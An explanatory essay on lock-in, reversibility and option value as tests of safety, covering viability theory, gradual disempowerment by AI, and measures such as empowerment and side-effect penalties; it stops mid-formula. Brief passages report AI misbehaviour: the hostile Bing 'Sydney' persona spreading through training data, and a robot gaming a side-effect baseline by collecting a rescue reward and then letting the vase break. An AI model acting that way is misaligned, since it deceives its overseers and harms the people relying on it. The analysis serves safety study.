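# Keeping future choices open as a test of safety: lock-in, goal revision, exit and reversibility

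## What it means to keep future choices open

Keeping future choices open is a standard for judging whether a technology, an institution or a whole society is safe. Someone who applies it considers both the harm an arrangement does today and what its members could still do if they later decided the arrangement was a mistake.

Farming is an old example of an arrangement that works well but can't be undone. It feeds nearly everyone alive, but the population it supports is far too large to live by hunting and gathering. Going back would mean mass starvation, and in most places the knowledge of how to live that way died out long ago. Farming also changed the values people might have judged it by. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that it brought larger groups to live close together, which favoured more hierarchical politics and probably moved people's values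 away from equality and towards an acceptance of rank. (AGI is artificial general intelligence: AI able to do essentially all tasks a human can, at least as well and as cheaply.) Farming may have been well worth all this, but someone who checked each year's harvest for signs of trouble could have found none even as going back became impossible.

### States, paths and ways back

A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment, in as much detail as the question needs. For a chess game, that means the position of the pieces and whose turn it is; for a country, it includes the laws, office-holders, buildings and much else. A *path* is a sequence of states in which each follows from the one before through somebody's move or some event. One state is *reachable* from another if a path leads to it, and when chance is involved, reachability is a matter of probability. Often a path leads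 from one state to another but not back. Engineers can turn a wooded valley into a reservoir in a few years, but no path leads back to the old woodland within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), a formal treatment of disputes with computer-checked proofs, assigns each move between two states to the decision-maker who can make it. It defines a set of forbidden, catastrophic states and a boundary made up of every other state from which a single party could move directly into catastrophe. No single move leads from the remaining states to a forbidden one, so catastrophe is avoided as long as every party is willing to stay within them. The paper also raises the question of whether it would be enough for catastrophic states to be reachable but never stable, so that nobody would remain in them. This clearly would not be enough for extinction,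 which cannot be undone once it happens.

Extinction is an *absorbing state*, meaning a state that can be entered but never left. Small chances of entering such a state add up over time. If the chance is one in a thousand each year, a society has a 63% chance of entering the state within a thousand years and a 99% chance within about 4,600. Finnveden and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that societies will probably end up fixing some of their features, given the spans of time involved. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but a society might learn to push it towards zero. They reply that a society that had made all such states permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something.

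*Stability* is a weaker condition. It is a tendency to stay in the present pattern, or return to it after a disturbance, and is usually pictured as a ball in a valley. *Energy-fed commitment* (2026), a simple physical model, shows how far stability can go without becoming absorbing. The system falls at random into one of two valleys and then reinforces that outcome. When the reinforcement reaches a critical strength (1/4, in the model's units), the other valley and the ridge between them merge and vanish, leaving the system only one place to rest. Shocks can still dislodge it, because every wall in the landscape has a finite height. If each shock has a chance *p* of doing so, the outcome survives about 1/*p* shocks on average, and that number grows exponentially with the strength at which the reinforcement levels off. Such lock-in is long-lasting but not permanent. That would be little comfort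 to people living inside the system, because an accident might end the state but they would have no power to leave it.

*Reversibility* is that power made specific: the ability of a named actor to undo a specified change within a stated time and cost. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) gives a precise version for groups of AI agents working together. A supervisor has a set of authorised interventions and a limited budget for responding. An intervention *J* qualifies when

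Risk(*J*) ≤ ε and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*

where Risk is the worst-case probability, over a fixed period, of one particular prohibited effect, and Service is the useful work that carries on. The group remains reversible while at least one qualifying intervention exists.

The paper's example is a logistics system that must stop dispatching goods into a closed region. Suppose the ceiling ε on risk is 1% and the floor *u* is 90% of normal deliveries everywhere else. Shutting down the whole system removes the risk but stops all deliveries, so it fails the floor. Withdrawing one agent's permission keeps 97% of deliveries going but leaves a 5% chance that another agent, working from an old approval, sends a lorry in, so it exceeds the ceiling. If the supervisor has no option that meets both limits, the system is not reversible in this sense, even though its off switch works. The definition covers only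 disturbances and evasions declared in advance. It also concerns only the group's power to go on producing the effect, so it does not address lorries already inside the closed region.

### Who could still change it

An inspector can judge whether the present state is acceptable by examining it. To judge whether future choices remain open, the inspector also has to ask who could still change that state, how they could do it, and how difficult or expensive it would be. The inspector can't infer any of these answers from the fact that things are running smoothly.

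*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) turns this into design questions. Its premise is that nobody can realistically build an open-ended AI system that acts through tools in a changing environment and is always correct. Better behaviour makes errors rarer, and limits on the system's powers keep the remaining errors from becoming irreversible on the scale of a civilisation. The people deploying a system should therefore ask which of its actions are materially irreversible, how it could widen its own permissions, and which human institutions could interrupt it in more than a symbolic way. The paper rightly warns against superficial claims that a human is "in the loop", since an official who signs off every decision but has no practical way to stop one does not affect what the system does.

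The *future choice space* is the set of futures that specified people can still bring about from the present state, given their powers and knowledge. The people must be specified because a dictator's choice space can widen every year while the subjects' shrinks, and a single total would hide this. Their knowledge matters because someone who has never heard of a right of appeal can't use it. Anyone who wants to measure open futures numerically must first settle whose choices to count and what those people know.

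### Revising, leaving and restoring

People who conclude that an arrangement was a mistake can try to change its purpose, leave it, or undo its effects. *Goal revision* means changing what a system aims at while it is running. *Exit* means leaving an arrangement for a workable alternative with bearable losses. *Restoration* means returning the affected state to what it was before the change. A system may allow one of these without allowing the others.

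Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting. They also observe that a dominant institution could prevent anyone from settling parts of space beyond its control. A world government that did both would let its citizens revise its goals but not leave. Its citizens also couldn't use a vote to bring back a species that an earlier policy had wiped out.

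Letting citizens leave can also close off future choices. If many independent groups set off from Earth in different directions, each free of the old arrangement, coordination among them may eventually become permanently infeasible. Finnveden and colleagues count that as a lock-in event in its own right. Everyone would have had an exit, but nobody could any longer revise a goal on behalf of humanity as a whole or call the ships back.

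Restoration by itself may do the least of these capacities to keep future choices open. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a regime that sets an AI to guard its constitution and stores copies of the original AI. The regime periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. He compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American constitution. The regime can restore the original almost perfectly, but it does so to prevent goal revision, and the people living under the constitution gain no way out of it.

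Revising a system's goals can damage its ability to make later revisions. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes levels of change. A change to a local rule may spoil one skill, whereas a change to the mechanism that revises rules may spoil the ability to detect or correct later problems. Replacing the standard by which a system judges itself poses a greater difficulty, because some standard has to approve the replacement. If the old standard approves it, the change is valid by that standard. If another does, someone has to specify it and explain how it relates to the old one. An inspector therefore learns little from hearing that a system "can revise its goals" without also knowing which goals it can revise and what would remain in place to catch a bad revision.

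### Two meanings of lock-in

"Lock-in" is the common word for losing these capacities, but writers use it in two senses that don't always apply to the same cases. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which might be extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia that never ends. For him, lock-in occurs when key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", so his sense of the word concerns whether anyone is able to change them.

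Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The uncertainty is notable beforehand, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have a non-negligible probability. If five value systems each had a 20% chance of prevailing before some event, and one of them had a 97% chance afterwards, the event was a lock-in, whether or not anyone had lost the power to choose differently. The probabilities are those an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still having to treat things like the weather as random.

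Their objection to the ability definition is practical. Calling a change impossible requires specifying who is trying to make it and what options they have, which is hard to do for beings designed to dislike the change. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, adds the case of rulers who could reshape society whenever they liked but never will. The ability definition excludes this case because nothing prevents the rulers from acting, yet he thinks such cases are among the main ones the word should cover. He concedes that the uncertainty definition is imprecise, since it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how big a fall is "significant". Under that definition, lock-in is simply a large amount of predictable path-dependence, meaning that the outcome depends heavily on how some earlier event happened to turn out.

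A society might argue about its values for several centuries, change course more than once, and then settle. Its members would still listen to a new argument and act on a good one, but they would have considered the alternatives so thoroughly that an informed observer would see almost no chance of this happening. The society is not locked in under the ability definition, since its members can still change whatever they like. But under the uncertainty definition it is as locked in as a society whose founders rashly fixed their first guess for all time. Finnveden and colleagues name this as a drawback of their own definition.

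Conversely, the future can remain uncertain after people have lost the ability to steer it. For example, rival powers may be caught in a contest that none of them can stop and whose outcome nobody can foresee.

| Case | Ability: can anyone change it? | Uncertainty: has it fallen sharply? |
|---|---|---|
| Society that reflected for centuries and still listens | Yes, so not locked in | Yes, so locked in |
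| Ruler who could change course and predictably will not | Yes, so not locked in | Yes, so locked in |
| Citizens designed to endorse their regime | Hard to say | Yes, so locked in |
| Settlers scattered beyond any coordination | No, so locked in | Yes, so locked in |
| Contest that nobody can stop, winner unknown | No, so locked in | No, so not locked in |

The reflective society and the immovable ruler get the same result in both columns, though hardly anyone would think them equally safe. They differ in why nothing changes and in who has the power to change it. A better argument would change the reflective society, but it would change the ruler's country only if the ruler happened to care. The ruler can change the country but its subjects can't, so a test of open choices has to rely mainly on ability and specify whose ability it means. The uncertainty definition is better for forecasting,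 and it is a useful check on the ability definition because it identifies powers that exist on paper but that nobody will ever use.

### From option value to viatopia

The argument for keeping choices open starts from doubt about what is worth choosing. In *Global Policy* in 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people may be badly confused about what makes a future good. If they are, he argued, there is great *option value* in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and to steer by it. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open when people expect to learn more. Bostrom's version needs both abilities, because a civilisation that could still choose any future but could no longer tell good from bad would have kept rather little option value.

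Bostrom also proposed Maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes it. According to that paper, the main defence of Maxipok is that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or some particular very large amount, so we can influence only the odds between the two. If events in the coming decades could fix any of a range of middling futures, survival alone keeps too little open. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* raises a different objection, that an option is worth having only if whoever holds it will use it well, and the futures people worry about most are not run by careful thinkers with good intentions. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask who will hold the option as well as whether it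 survives.

Ord and MacAskill proposed a *long reflection* as a way to use the option well. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in the blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describes it as a lasting condition in which humanity is "safe from calamity" and has room to reflect and debate. Ord makes it the second of three phases. Humanity first reduces existential risk to a lasting low level, then works out what to do with its potential, then does it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explains that the thinking should come before the later choices because some of them may be impossible to revise. He told Andy Fitch in another interview that the phase could take centuries, with no need to seize on the first idea that comes along. He called humanity today "pluripotent", a seed that could still grow in many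 different ways.

Ord's podcast interviewers wondered whether all this would look less like philosophy and more like politics. Ord granted that political discourse is very poor at present. He wanted conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than whatever compromise ends the current factions' fighting, and he did not claim that this would be easy. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, records a more awkward objection: reaching a period of long reflection already requires some of the decisions that the period is meant for. It adds that trade-offs between reducing risk and keeping moral options open are pervasive, so it may not be possible to secure safety first and reflect afterwards. For example, a world authority strong enough to end the danger of war for good might also be impossible to remove later.

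MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea, *viatopia*. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes it as a state of society in which existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, many possible futures remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), his fuller statement, defines it as an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society can aim for such a state without knowing which future is best, just as a teenager with no career in mind can know that a good education keeps options open. MacAskill contrasts this outlook with utopianism, which picks an ideal end state and has often picked badly, and with the futurist Kevin Kelly's "protopianism", which takes the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism is more defensible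 than utopianism, but that it gives no way to rank many huge problems that arrive together, for example when deciding whether to speed AI up for the sake of medicine or slow it down for the sake of wisdom.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes preserved optionality, so that a wide variety of futures stay possible, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that preserve it. These aims conflict, because the stability rules out at least the futures in which people abolish open debate. Finnveden and colleagues accept this trade-off, saying that some stability may be necessary to permanently prevent the lock-in of bad values. They cite a similar principle from a footnote of Ord's, which is to lock in the minimisation of lock-in. They also acknowledge that protecting a few endorsed sources of change might require some of the same procedures as fixing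 particular values permanently. Anyone judging the safety of such a society would want to check early who or what runs those procedures, and who could dismiss them.

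## How a stable system can lose its alternatives

People rarely use the means of leaving or undoing an arrangement while it is running, so those means can disappear without affecting the usual measures of safety, such as output, error rate and compliance with the rules. A warehouse that chains its fire exits shut still ships as many parcels the next day, and it may even ship more because it can now put shelving in front of the doors.

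### Steady catches from a weakening lake

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes two properties that other ecologists tended to conflate. Holling calls a system more stable the faster and more smoothly it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. *Resilience* is a system's ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among its parts.

The trout population of Lake Michigan was quite stable, but it became steadily less able to absorb shocks. From 1898 to 1940 the yearly catch fluctuated around six million pounds. It then rose noticeably for four years, so the fishery would have looked healthy to anyone judging it by the catch, but by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that spread through the Great Lakes after engineers built the Welland Canal. Lampreys were still very scarce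 at the time, but the fishing fleet was probably already taking as many trout as the lake could replace, so a small extra loss was enough to cause the collapse. Holling thinks that without the lamprey, some other shock, such as a change in the climate or a new competitor, would have had the same effect.

Easing the pressure on a system does not always restore its old state. The herring of Lake Erie collapsed in the early 1920s and stayed scarce even after fishing declined. Holling's explanation is that a lake can have more than one *domain of attraction*, a range of conditions from which it tends towards the same pattern, and that fishing had pushed the herring from one domain into another. The same thing happened on dry cattle ranges in the western United States, where trees and shrubs such as mesquite were replacing the grass. A 17-year experiment showed that once the trees were big and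 dense enough to use up the moisture, removing the cattle no longer brought the grass back, and people had to clear the trees to restore it.

The balsam fir forest of eastern Canada is the opposite case. An insect called the spruce budworm has broken out there six times since the early 1700s, each time destroying much of the mature fir. Between outbreaks the fir crowds out spruce and birch, but each outbreak lets them recover while young fir grows. The forest is very unstable by Holling's definition, yet it has kept the same species for centuries. Holling concluded that managing a resource for the largest steady yield may use up its resilience, and he advised managers to keep options open.

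But resilience isn't always desirable. A polluted lake can be resilient, and so can a police state that absorbs every attempt at reform. Anyone who uses Holling's distinction as a test of safety has to specify what should persist.

### States that satisfy every rule and are already lost

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin built a theory that begins with that specification. Aubin (2008), in *Ockham’s razor*, takes a set *K* of all the states that satisfy some list of constraints. From any starting state *x*, the system can follow various paths, depending on what the people controlling it do. The *viability kernel* of *K* is

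Viab(*K*) = { *x* in *K* : at least one path from *x* stays in *K* at every later time }

A state that is in *K* and outside the kernel satisfies every constraint now, but every path from it breaks one of them after a finite time.

A car travelling at 100 km/h through a single-lane tunnel, 30 metres from a fallen rock, is in such a state. It is undamaged and within the speed limit, but it needs about 48 metres to stop, so nothing the driver does will prevent a crash.

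Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, computed the kernel for a model of a lake surrounded by farms. Phosphorus from the farms feeds algae and turns the water murky. If *P* is the phosphorus in the water and *L* is the amount the farms add each year, then with Martin's settings

d*P*/d*t* = *L* − *bP* + *P*⁸/(1 + *P*⁸)

The middle term is the phosphorus the lake loses, and the last is the phosphorus its sediment releases, which rises steeply once *P* is high. The water counts as clear while *P* is at most 0.5. The farms need *L* to be at least 0.1 to make a profit, and the law caps it at 1. Farmers can't change their methods quickly, so *L* can fall by at most 0.1 a year.

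Suppose *b* is 0.8, *L* is 0.6 and *P* is 0.2. The water is well within the limit, and the farms are profitable and legal. If the manager now cuts phosphorus as fast as the model allows, the lake still turns murky after about 1.4 years, then clears about a year later. Any gentler policy does worse. In a lake that sheds phosphorus more slowly (*b* = 0.4), the water turns murky within nine months from the same starting point and never recovers, even if the farms later stop adding phosphorus altogether.

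If the farms could cut by 0.2 a year instead, the first lake would never turn murky. Its phosphorus would peak at about 0.43 and then fall. Both versions start with the same water and farms, so measuring these more carefully wouldn't tell the manager which version applied, and the manager would need to know how fast the farms can change.

In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) explains why people in charge may not look into such things in time. While the system is away from the boundary of the safe region, the policy they inherited works, so they have no reason to replace it. At the boundary, they must find a policy that turns the system back or enlarge the region by relaxing the constraints. For the lake, relaxing the constraints would mean lowering the standard for what counts as clear water.

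The kernel is a weak test of open choices in one respect, because it requires only one acceptable path. A population with a single tolerable future and no say in it could be inside the kernel. To test for choice, someone has to add the constraint that people can still undo the arrangement. The definition is also better suited to cases in which a controller picks the path. If chance picks it, the system may not follow the one good path. Aubin also considers the stricter set of states from which every path is acceptable. Few real arrangements could meet that standard, so it is more useful to ask how likely a way out is to survive.

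### Five ways out

Suppose a city hands its benefit payments to an automated system that pays everyone correctly and on time. Any one of five things would be enough to undo the decision: a rival supplier, clerks who can do the work by hand, records that other software can read, a contract clause that allows cancellation, or a court that could order a change. Each remaining option has a 5% chance of disappearing in any year, independently of the others, and nobody restores it once it is gone. The rival may go bankrupt, for instance, or the last skilled clerk may retire.

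Each route has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of surviving 30 years, so the city can expect about one of the five to remain. The chance that none remains is (1 − 0.215)⁵, or about 30%, and it rises to about 79% after 60 years. The payments are perfect throughout, so the city's performance reports look the same in year 60 as in year 1. Counting the routes would have given plenty of warning, because after ten years three remain on average and the chance that all have gone is only 1%.

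Real routes often share a cause of failure. In the extreme case, all five depend on one department's budget and disappear together. The expected number left after 30 years is still about one, but the chance of having none is 79%, compared with 30% if the routes fail independently. In a milder case, there is a 1% chance each year of an event that removes every route, such as a merger that comes with a new law, while each route's total annual risk stays at 5%. The chance of having no route after ten years rises from 1% to 10%, though after 60 years it is almost the same as in the independent case. Ignoring shared causes is therefore most misleading in the early years, when a long list of routes is most reassuring.

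Repair has a much larger effect. Suppose each lost route has a 20% chance of being reopened each year, as long as at least one other route still works. Then about four of the five routes are typically open, and the chance of losing all five within 60 years is about 1%. Without repair, the city would need nearly a hundred independent routes to keep the risk that low.

| Assumption | No route left after 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years |
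|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses, no repair | 1% | 30% | 79% |
| 1% yearly chance of losing all at once | 10% | 39% | 81% |
| All five always lost together | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| Independent losses, 20% yearly repair | under 1% | under 1% | about 1% |

A route counts only if it would work in practice, and the logistics system in *From Emergence to Reversibility* showed that not every off switch does. The 5% and 20% are invented, but Holling describes a laboratory experiment in which separation and repair had a similar effect. Predatory mites and their prey lived together in small enclosures. When the mites could move freely, the swings in their numbers grew until the system broke down. When the experimenters put up barriers, both species persisted, because a local extinction no longer spread everywhere and mites from elsewhere could resettle the empty patch.

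### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could take away people's power to correct their own society without any AI system seizing control. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

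In the economy, wages pay for most of what people buy. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and most income no longer goes to workers. Some alternatives disappear even earlier, because once people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to train them. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or a basic income and the economy grows rapidly, but they steadily lose influence over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

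Because ideas needed people to carry them, an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This rough safeguard on culture weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot fell into a volatile, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

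States have relied on their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue have less need for taxpayers, and they tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and if AI also ran its security forces, there would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but citizens would have little leverage over a government that ignored them.

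Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check, because influence between them can work for or against people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing the problem in one system can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the economy, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The incentive to use AI because it does more for less also acts on all three systems at once. Since all three rely on human participation, they are not independent routes for correcting a mistake and are closer to the rows of the table in which routes fail together.

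This makes the process hard to attribute to anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents. It says much of the remedy depends on how society integrates AI and whether people's basic needs are met. Making each AI system obedient would not be enough, because control could be lost even if every system followed its instructions.

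The argument rests on plausible mechanisms and historical parallels, and it includes no estimate of how likely the process is or how fast it would happen. The oil states are only a partial precedent, since they still need human soldiers and police. Nobody has observed a state that needs hardly any people, so there is little evidence for the most extreme outcome. For the same reason, past recoveries from bad government are weak evidence that people could recover from such a state.

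### Doing what people ask

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) makes a related argument about individuals. An *intent-aligned* system does what its user wants. The paper argues that this standard is too weak because the system can also influence what the user wants. It defines *agency* as the future availability of options that serve a person's well-being, and the means to pursue them.

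A listener might ask a truthful assistant for music every evening, and the assistant might suggest what the listener is most likely to enjoy. As the listener grows fonder of whatever is familiar, the assistant's predictions gradually become narrower and more accurate. After some years, only one kind of music appeals to the listener, even though the assistant has met every request.

Mitelut and colleagues built simple simulations of this loop with software agents that learn from reward. They say two conditions are enough for options to disappear: some choices are more rewarding or more likely to succeed than others, and recommendations affect how much the person values each choice. In their simulations, an AI system could drastically change a person's goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than others. They suggest a hard limit on how far such a system may shift its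 user's values.

Asking users whether they feel in control may not reveal the problem. According to one leading account, the brain compares the predicted result of an action with what happens, and a match produces the feeling of having caused it. That comparison can help people tell whether they moved their own arm, but not where the wish to move it came from.

Their proposed remedy is to score an action's effect on agency separately from its usefulness. They first add up the value *f* of each goal open to a person, then notice that a large gain in one goal could justify wiping out the others. So they multiply the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor ζ:

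*K*′ = Σ *U*ᵢ · *f*(*g*ᵢ, after the action), where *U*ᵢ = 1 if goal *i* has kept its value and ζᵢ if it has not

This penalty has a flaw. Say three goals are worth 4, 3 and 3, and an action raises the first to 12 and reduces the others to zero. The penalty then multiplies zero, so the score is 12, which beats the original 10 whatever ζ is. A penalty on the size of the drop would have the intended effect. Subtracting twice the loss, for example, gives 12 − 2 × 6 = 0, which is below 10, so the system would leave the person's goals alone.

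Mitelut and colleagues also claim more than they show. They say that intent-aligned systems necessarily converge on the loss of agency, but their simulations show only that this can happen when recommendations change what people value. How strongly real recommendations do so is an empirical question. A listener could also ask for unfamiliar music, and a system that complied would widen their options.

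### Resistance, progress and upheaval

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so their paths may branch or reverse. Expectations alone can have large effects. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the prospect of very powerful AI might set off a major social conflict long before the technology arrives.

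This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. In the example of the city, resistance is a form of repair, and even a modest rate of repair changed the result completely. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice, and answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence opinion and policy, and that countries which held back would fall behind those that did not. Timing then matters a lot, because a strike works while employers need workers, so a public that objects early has tools that a later one may lack. Jedlička's own list of neglected social mechanisms also includes lock-in, and a conflict over AI could close off choices as well as reopen them.

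A different objection is that losing options is often just progress. A town that installs mains water and fills in its wells has fewer ways to get water, but hardly anyone would call it less safe. Mitelut and colleagues partly allow for this by counting only goals that promote well-being, but somebody has to decide which goals those are. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how AI that helps people differs from AI that displaces their influence. The town example suggests looking at whether people can undo the change. Filling in the wells matters little if residents can dig new ones or vote out the water board, but it matters a great deal if one company controls the pipes, the land and the council.

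Instability destroys options too. Holling's budworm forest persists as a forest, but individual firs die in each outbreak, and people would not accept that for themselves. In his models, a population dies out when its swings grow large enough to take it below the number it needs to reproduce. A civil war can close the courts, burn the records and scatter the skilled staff within a year, which is the shared shock in the second row of the table. The manager of Martin's lake can cut phosphorus quickly only if an authority is stable enough to make the farmers comply.

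## Measuring how many futures remain open

Counting the ways out of the city's payment system was easy because the example came with a list of five. In real situations, someone has to draw up the list, and their choices decide much of the answer. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to measure how many futures remain open, and it helps to treat each as fixing a problem with the one before.

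### Menus and later tastes

Economists call the set of things a person can choose from a *menu*. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, and they proposed three rules:

- All menus with one item offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Two items offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

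Together the rules allow only one ranking, by the number of items, though each rule sounds harmless on its own. Suppose people can leave an island by a white ferry, a blue ferry or a plane. By the first rule, a menu with only the white ferry offers as much freedom as a menu with only the plane. By the third rule, the two menus remain equal when the blue ferry is added to both, so two ferries of different colours offer as much freedom as a ferry and a plane. The third rule causes the problem, because a plane adds more to a ferry than a second ferry does. Counting also gives a leaky raft that nobody would board as much weight as any other option.

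An older theorem, which the economist David Kreps published in 1979, offers a way round this. Kreps considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, when their tastes may have changed. The value of a menu *A* is then

*V*(*A*) = Σ *p*ₛ · max *U*(*x*, *s*), taking the best *x* in *A* for each *s*

where *s* runs over the tastes the person might have later, *p*ₛ is the chance of each, and *U* is how much an item is worth to someone with those tastes. Say an islander has a 70% chance of staying healthy, when the ferry is worth 10 and the plane 4, and a 30% chance of falling ill, when the ferry is worth 2 and the plane 10. The ferry alone is worth 7.6. Adding the plane raises the value to 10, while a second ferry adds nothing.

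Kreps proved that a ranking of menus fits this form if a larger menu is never worse and if items that add nothing to one menu also add nothing to any larger menu containing it. But many different sets of tastes and probabilities fit the same ranking, so anyone using the formula has to supply them. This is awkward when something is influencing the tastes themselves. In the earlier example of the listener whose assistant gradually narrowed their taste to one kind of music, the formula would show no loss when the other kinds disappeared, provided nobody expected the old tastes to return.

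### Influence without goals

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that needs no list of tastes. They called it *empowerment*, and it is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry into the later state of the world:

𝔈 = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *A* is the action and *S*′ is the later state. The *mutual information* *I*(*A*; *S*′) is how much an observer who saw only the later state would learn about the action, measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is over all the ways the person could assign probabilities to their actions.

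When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. Both ferries take the islander to the same pier, so they count once, as long as the description of the state leaves out the colour of the boat. Two buttons that always produce two different results give 1 bit. If each button produces the other's result one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the world changes constantly but the person's actions have no effect on it, empowerment is zero.

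A measure that leaves out goals can favour options nobody wants, though. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two possible robot assistants. One lets a person flip any of seven switches that matter to nobody, but blocks all four of the things the person might want. The other freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals. With the switches, the person has eight possible moves at each of three steps (seven flips, or doing nothing), which makes 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The useful assistant allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none at all. An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches, and adding more switches would widen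 the margin without limit.

Empowerment also ignores whether controls do what people expect. Shuffling the keys on a keyboard doesn't change empowerment, because the same amount of information can still flow from the keys to the screen. In a two-goal example from the same paper, a person's controls work 90% of the time. If the controls are swapped and the person keeps using them in the old way, they never succeed. Someone with time to learn the new layout would recover, so the flaw matters most when a system changes faster than people can follow.

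### What an action closes off

Empowerment measures the options open at one moment. A developer who wants an AI system to avoid closing off options also needs to know how much the system reduced them, which requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built such a comparison. They define the reachability of a state *s* from a state *x* as

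*R*(*x*; *s*) = max E[γ^*N*]

where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *s*, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over ways of acting. The discount γ is at most 1 and makes distant states count for less. If γ is exactly 1, *R* is the probability of ever getting there. The penalty for an AI system that has brought about state *x* is its average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state *b*:

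Penalty = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(0, *R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*))

where the sum runs over all |*S*| states. If a cleaning robot breaks a vase, every state with that vase intact becomes unreachable. If these are half of all states and all of them were reachable before, the penalty is 0.5 when γ is 1. A simpler rule would ask only whether the robot could still get back to where it started. But once it had broken one vase the answer would be no, and it could smash the rest of the room at no further cost. Comparing all states avoids this.

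Choosing the baseline was harder than writing the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalised for changes it didn't make. When it sees someone about to eat a plate of sushi, it has a reason to take the food away, because eating is irreversible. The baseline could instead be the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing from the start. But if the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt, it can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match the baseline, in which the vase broke. The 2018 paper compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. In a set of *gridworlds*, small worlds of squares like a board game, this baseline together with relative reachability avoided both kinds of behaviour, and simpler combinations failed.

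The stepwise baseline also has a flaw. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door. Once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing means leaving it open, so the robot has no reason to close it unless the designers also penalized it, when it opened the door, for what the wind would do later.

Comparing every state is hopeless in a large world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with a handful of extra goals, called auxiliary reward functions. The AI doesn't pursue these goals, but it must remain about as able to pursue them as if it had done nothing. Let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the best score it could get on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, and let *a*₀ be doing nothing. Then

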